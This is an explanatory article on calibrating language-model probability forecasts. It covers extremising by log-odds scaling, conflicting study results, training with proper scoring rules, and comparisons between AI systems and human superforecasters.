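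Random error between runs pulls the average forecast towards 50%. Suppose the evidence supports a 95% chance, which is odds of 19 to 1. One run overstates the odds fourfold and gives 98.7%, and another understates them fourfold and gives 82.6%. Their average is 90.7%, because the higher forecast could exceed 95% by at most five percentage points, while the lower one had much more room to fall.

Averaged forecasts can be too close to 50% even without noise. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 yes-or-no questions about elections, and the answer to half of them is yes. One forecaster reads polls and the other reads economic data. Each source points to the right answer 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both forecasters say 80% when their source points to yes and 20% when it points to no, so both are calibrated.

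| Forecasts | Questions | Events that happen | Actual rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34 | 32 | 94% | 80% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32 | 16 | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34 | 2 | 6% | 20% |

When both forecasters give 80%, the polls and the economic data support the same conclusion, and together they justify 94%. The average is only 80%, because averaging doesn't count the agreement as extra evidence. Its Brier score (0.131) is better than either forecaster's alone (0.160), but someone who saw both sources could reach 0.118.

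Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated and not sharp enough. If both forecasters had read the same polls, they would always have agreed, and their average of 80% would have been right.

### Extremising

The usual remedy is *extremising*, which moves a forecast away from 50% after the forecaster has given it. The standard formula multiplies the log-odds by a constant $d$:

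$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = d\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3 and log-odds of 0.847. If $d$ is the square root of 3, or about 1.73, multiplying by $d$ gives new log-odds of 1.468, which are odds of about 4.3 to 1, or 81%. Similarly, 30% becomes 19% and 90% becomes 98%, while 50% stays the same. The formula is a special case of *Platt scaling*. Yeh and colleagues used the same formula with an added constant to correct the wording of replies.

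For the two election forecasters, the best constant is 2, which turns the average of 80% into 94%. A constant of the square root of 3 gives 92% and achieves nearly all of the possible improvement. But if the forecasters had read the same polls, changing 80% to 92% would have worsened their Brier score from 0.160 to 0.174.

Whether extremising helps depends on how often the events happen. Under the Brier score, moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, which is the midpoint.

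### Two tests with opposite results

Alur and colleagues set the constant to the square root of 3, a value that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed for combining forecasts. Because they chose it in advance, it was not tailored to the test questions. The Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076, and the largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%.

The final figure is also the score of the complete system, in which a supervising model searches for more news to settle disagreements between the ten agents. The supervisor may therefore explain part of the gain, though by itself it improved the score only to 0.1125. Averaging the agents' log-odds and extremising the result, without a supervisor, gave a score of 0.1085.

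Extremising also improved human forecasts. ForecastBench includes predictions by *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The best constant for their median forecasts was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA system. Preference training can't explain the superforecasters' pull towards 50%, so at least some of the pull probably comes from combining forecasts.

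A year later, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 access to a search engine and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Extremising its forecasts by the same constant worsened its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

| | AIA system | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Forecasts before extremising | Combined from ten runs | Single runs |
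| Brier score before extremising | 0.1140 | 0.1517 |
| Brier score after extremising | 0.1076 | 0.1542 |
| Brier score of a plain ten-run average | 0.1140 | 0.1417 |

The best explanation is probably that the first test extremised combined forecasts and the second extremised single ones. Yuan and colleagues describe their starting forecasts as an average in one place, but 0.1517 is the score they report for single runs.

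Extremising a single run magnifies its noise. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but half the runs give 55% and half give 85%. Extremising changes these to 59% and 95%, which raises the average squared error relative to 70% from 0.023 to 0.038. Averaging the original runs gives 70%, which removes the error.

GPT-5.1's answers are quite noisy. When the researchers asked it for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, the sum was typically about 22 percentage points away from 100%. Averaging ten runs cut this gap to about 11 points, while extremising single runs widened it to about 27.

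The difference may also come from the model, since GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3. The prompt doesn't explain it. GPT-5.1 was told that the scoring would penalise overconfidence, which if anything should have pushed its forecasts closer to fifty per cent and made extremising more useful.

The mix of questions could also change the result. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic data. Its developers fit the constant to past forecasts instead of fixing it in advance and add a separate correction for each source.

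Extremising is especially risky when a model lacks evidence. On 64 live market questions, the AIA system scored 0.100 with news and 0.361 without it. A forecast of 50% on every question would have scored 0.25, so the system must often have been confident and wrong without news. If it still extremised those forecasts, extremising made the errors worse.

Extremising GPT-5.1's ten-run average and checking whether 0.1417 improves would settle the conflict directly. Yuan and colleagues don't report that test, or whether chance could explain the small loss from extremising single runs.

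Their own method generates related questions, such as the opposite of the original, and collects a forecast and its reasoning for each. A smaller model, trained on past outcomes, then reconciles the forecasts. This improved the Brier score to 0.1375, but only to 0.1476 when the smaller model wasn't given the reasoning. The reasoning can show whether a particular forecast of 70% should move up or down, whereas a fixed formula adjusts every 70% forecast the same way. The method's advantage over a plain ten-run average could be due to chance.

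### Training a forecaster on real outcomes

A developer can also train the model to give better probabilities in the first place. Turtel and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters. They trained five copies, each rewarded by a different proper scoring rule: the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the beta family.

Each question concerned a real event, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 2026. The model was given summaries of news published before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and gave a probability. The researchers scored the probability against what happened. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. Their version of GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the step that had made forecasts overconfident in earlier research.

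| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Of the test events, 28.5% happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat that score by 0.018 and the best trained copies by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage over the base rate.

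The copy trained on the Brier score was best at ranking events by likelihood, and the copy trained on the log score was best calibrated. When the researchers trained each of these two copies three times, only the calibration advantage remained. Average AUROC was identical, at 0.740, but calibration error was still lower for the log score (0.043 against 0.066).

Beta(8,8) did worst, with a calibration error barely lower than the untrained model's. It gives a model little reward for distinguishing a 2% chance from a 10% chance, which may make it a poor fit for questions where most of the events don't happen.

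### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also split each improvement in the Brier score into three parts. *Bias* is a tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low on average. *Information* is variation in the forecasts that goes with the outcomes, and *noise* is variation unrelated to them. A rain adviser who adds 10 points to every forecast is biased. A barometer would give the adviser more information, and giving different forecasts on identical mornings is noise.

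Separating bias, noise and lack of information helps a developer choose a remedy. Subtracting a constant can correct bias, and averaging repeated answers reduces noise, but a lack of information requires better evidence or better reasoning. Murphy's split is less useful for this choice because bias and noise can both appear in it as calibration error.

The table shows how much each part contributed, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative figure means the part got worse. The figures are estimates from a statistical model of the forecasts.

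| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log and Brier copies had nearly the same Brier score, but the log copy gave steadier answers, while the Brier copy's forecasts contained more information about the outcomes. This contrast held in the repeated training runs. The log copy may therefore suit someone who will act on a single forecast, and the Brier copy someone who can average several. Taking the median of five answers improved the log copy's score by 0.0026, the Brier copy's by 0.0038, and the untrained model's by 0.0073.

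Reducing bias was the largest part of the improvement for four of the five rewards. For Beta(8,8), it contributed about as much as information. Some of that bias may have been a lean towards 50%, because a model that leans that way forecasts too high on average when most events don't happen. Consistent with this, the trained copies gave many more low probabilities than the untrained model. But splitting the improvement into these parts can't distinguish a lean towards 50% from a general tendency to predict that events will happen.

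### AI and expert forecasters in late 2026

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 language models on 464 questions. The best, o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

The gap has since nearly closed. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. On each yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is

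$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the AI team gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}.$$

The AI team's average score against the professionals was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for that summer, a gap between the AI team and the professionals that chance could easily explain. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20.03 would mean that the AI team gave it 57%, and −0.26 would mean 69.8%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system.

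The summer results also show a limit to combining forecasts. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best, so adding weak forecasters can lower a team's score more than their variety raises it.

ForecastBench results are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human predictions date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this use of a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

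Most of these leading systems are specialised and use software to search for news and combine many forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast may therefore get a less accurate one.

### Do the newest models still lean towards 50%?

The evidence is thin. A team that stayed far too close to 50% would struggle to match the professionals on Metaculus, unless it had much better information. But the Metaculus result describes the median of ten specialised systems, whose makers may already correct their models' probabilities.

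Some ForecastBench scores are even less informative, because the test supplies the current market price with its market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant had reliably beaten that price by August 2026. A system can score well on these questions by staying close to the price, so a good score is little evidence of how it would forecast without it.

Yuan and colleagues' more direct test suggests that single forecasts from GPT-5.1 were not close enough to fifty per cent for a constant as large as the square root of 3 to help. A smaller constant might still have helped, and GPT-5.1 is now a year old. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra gave forecasts that were too extreme when it rated its chances on open problems in geometry.

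A developer can check a model by finding the constant that gives its past forecasts the best score. A constant above 1 means the forecasts were too close to 50%, and one below 1 means they were too extreme. The developer should fit the constant separately for each kind of question, and should use single runs if users will see single runs, because a constant fitted to ten-run averages could make a single forecast worse.
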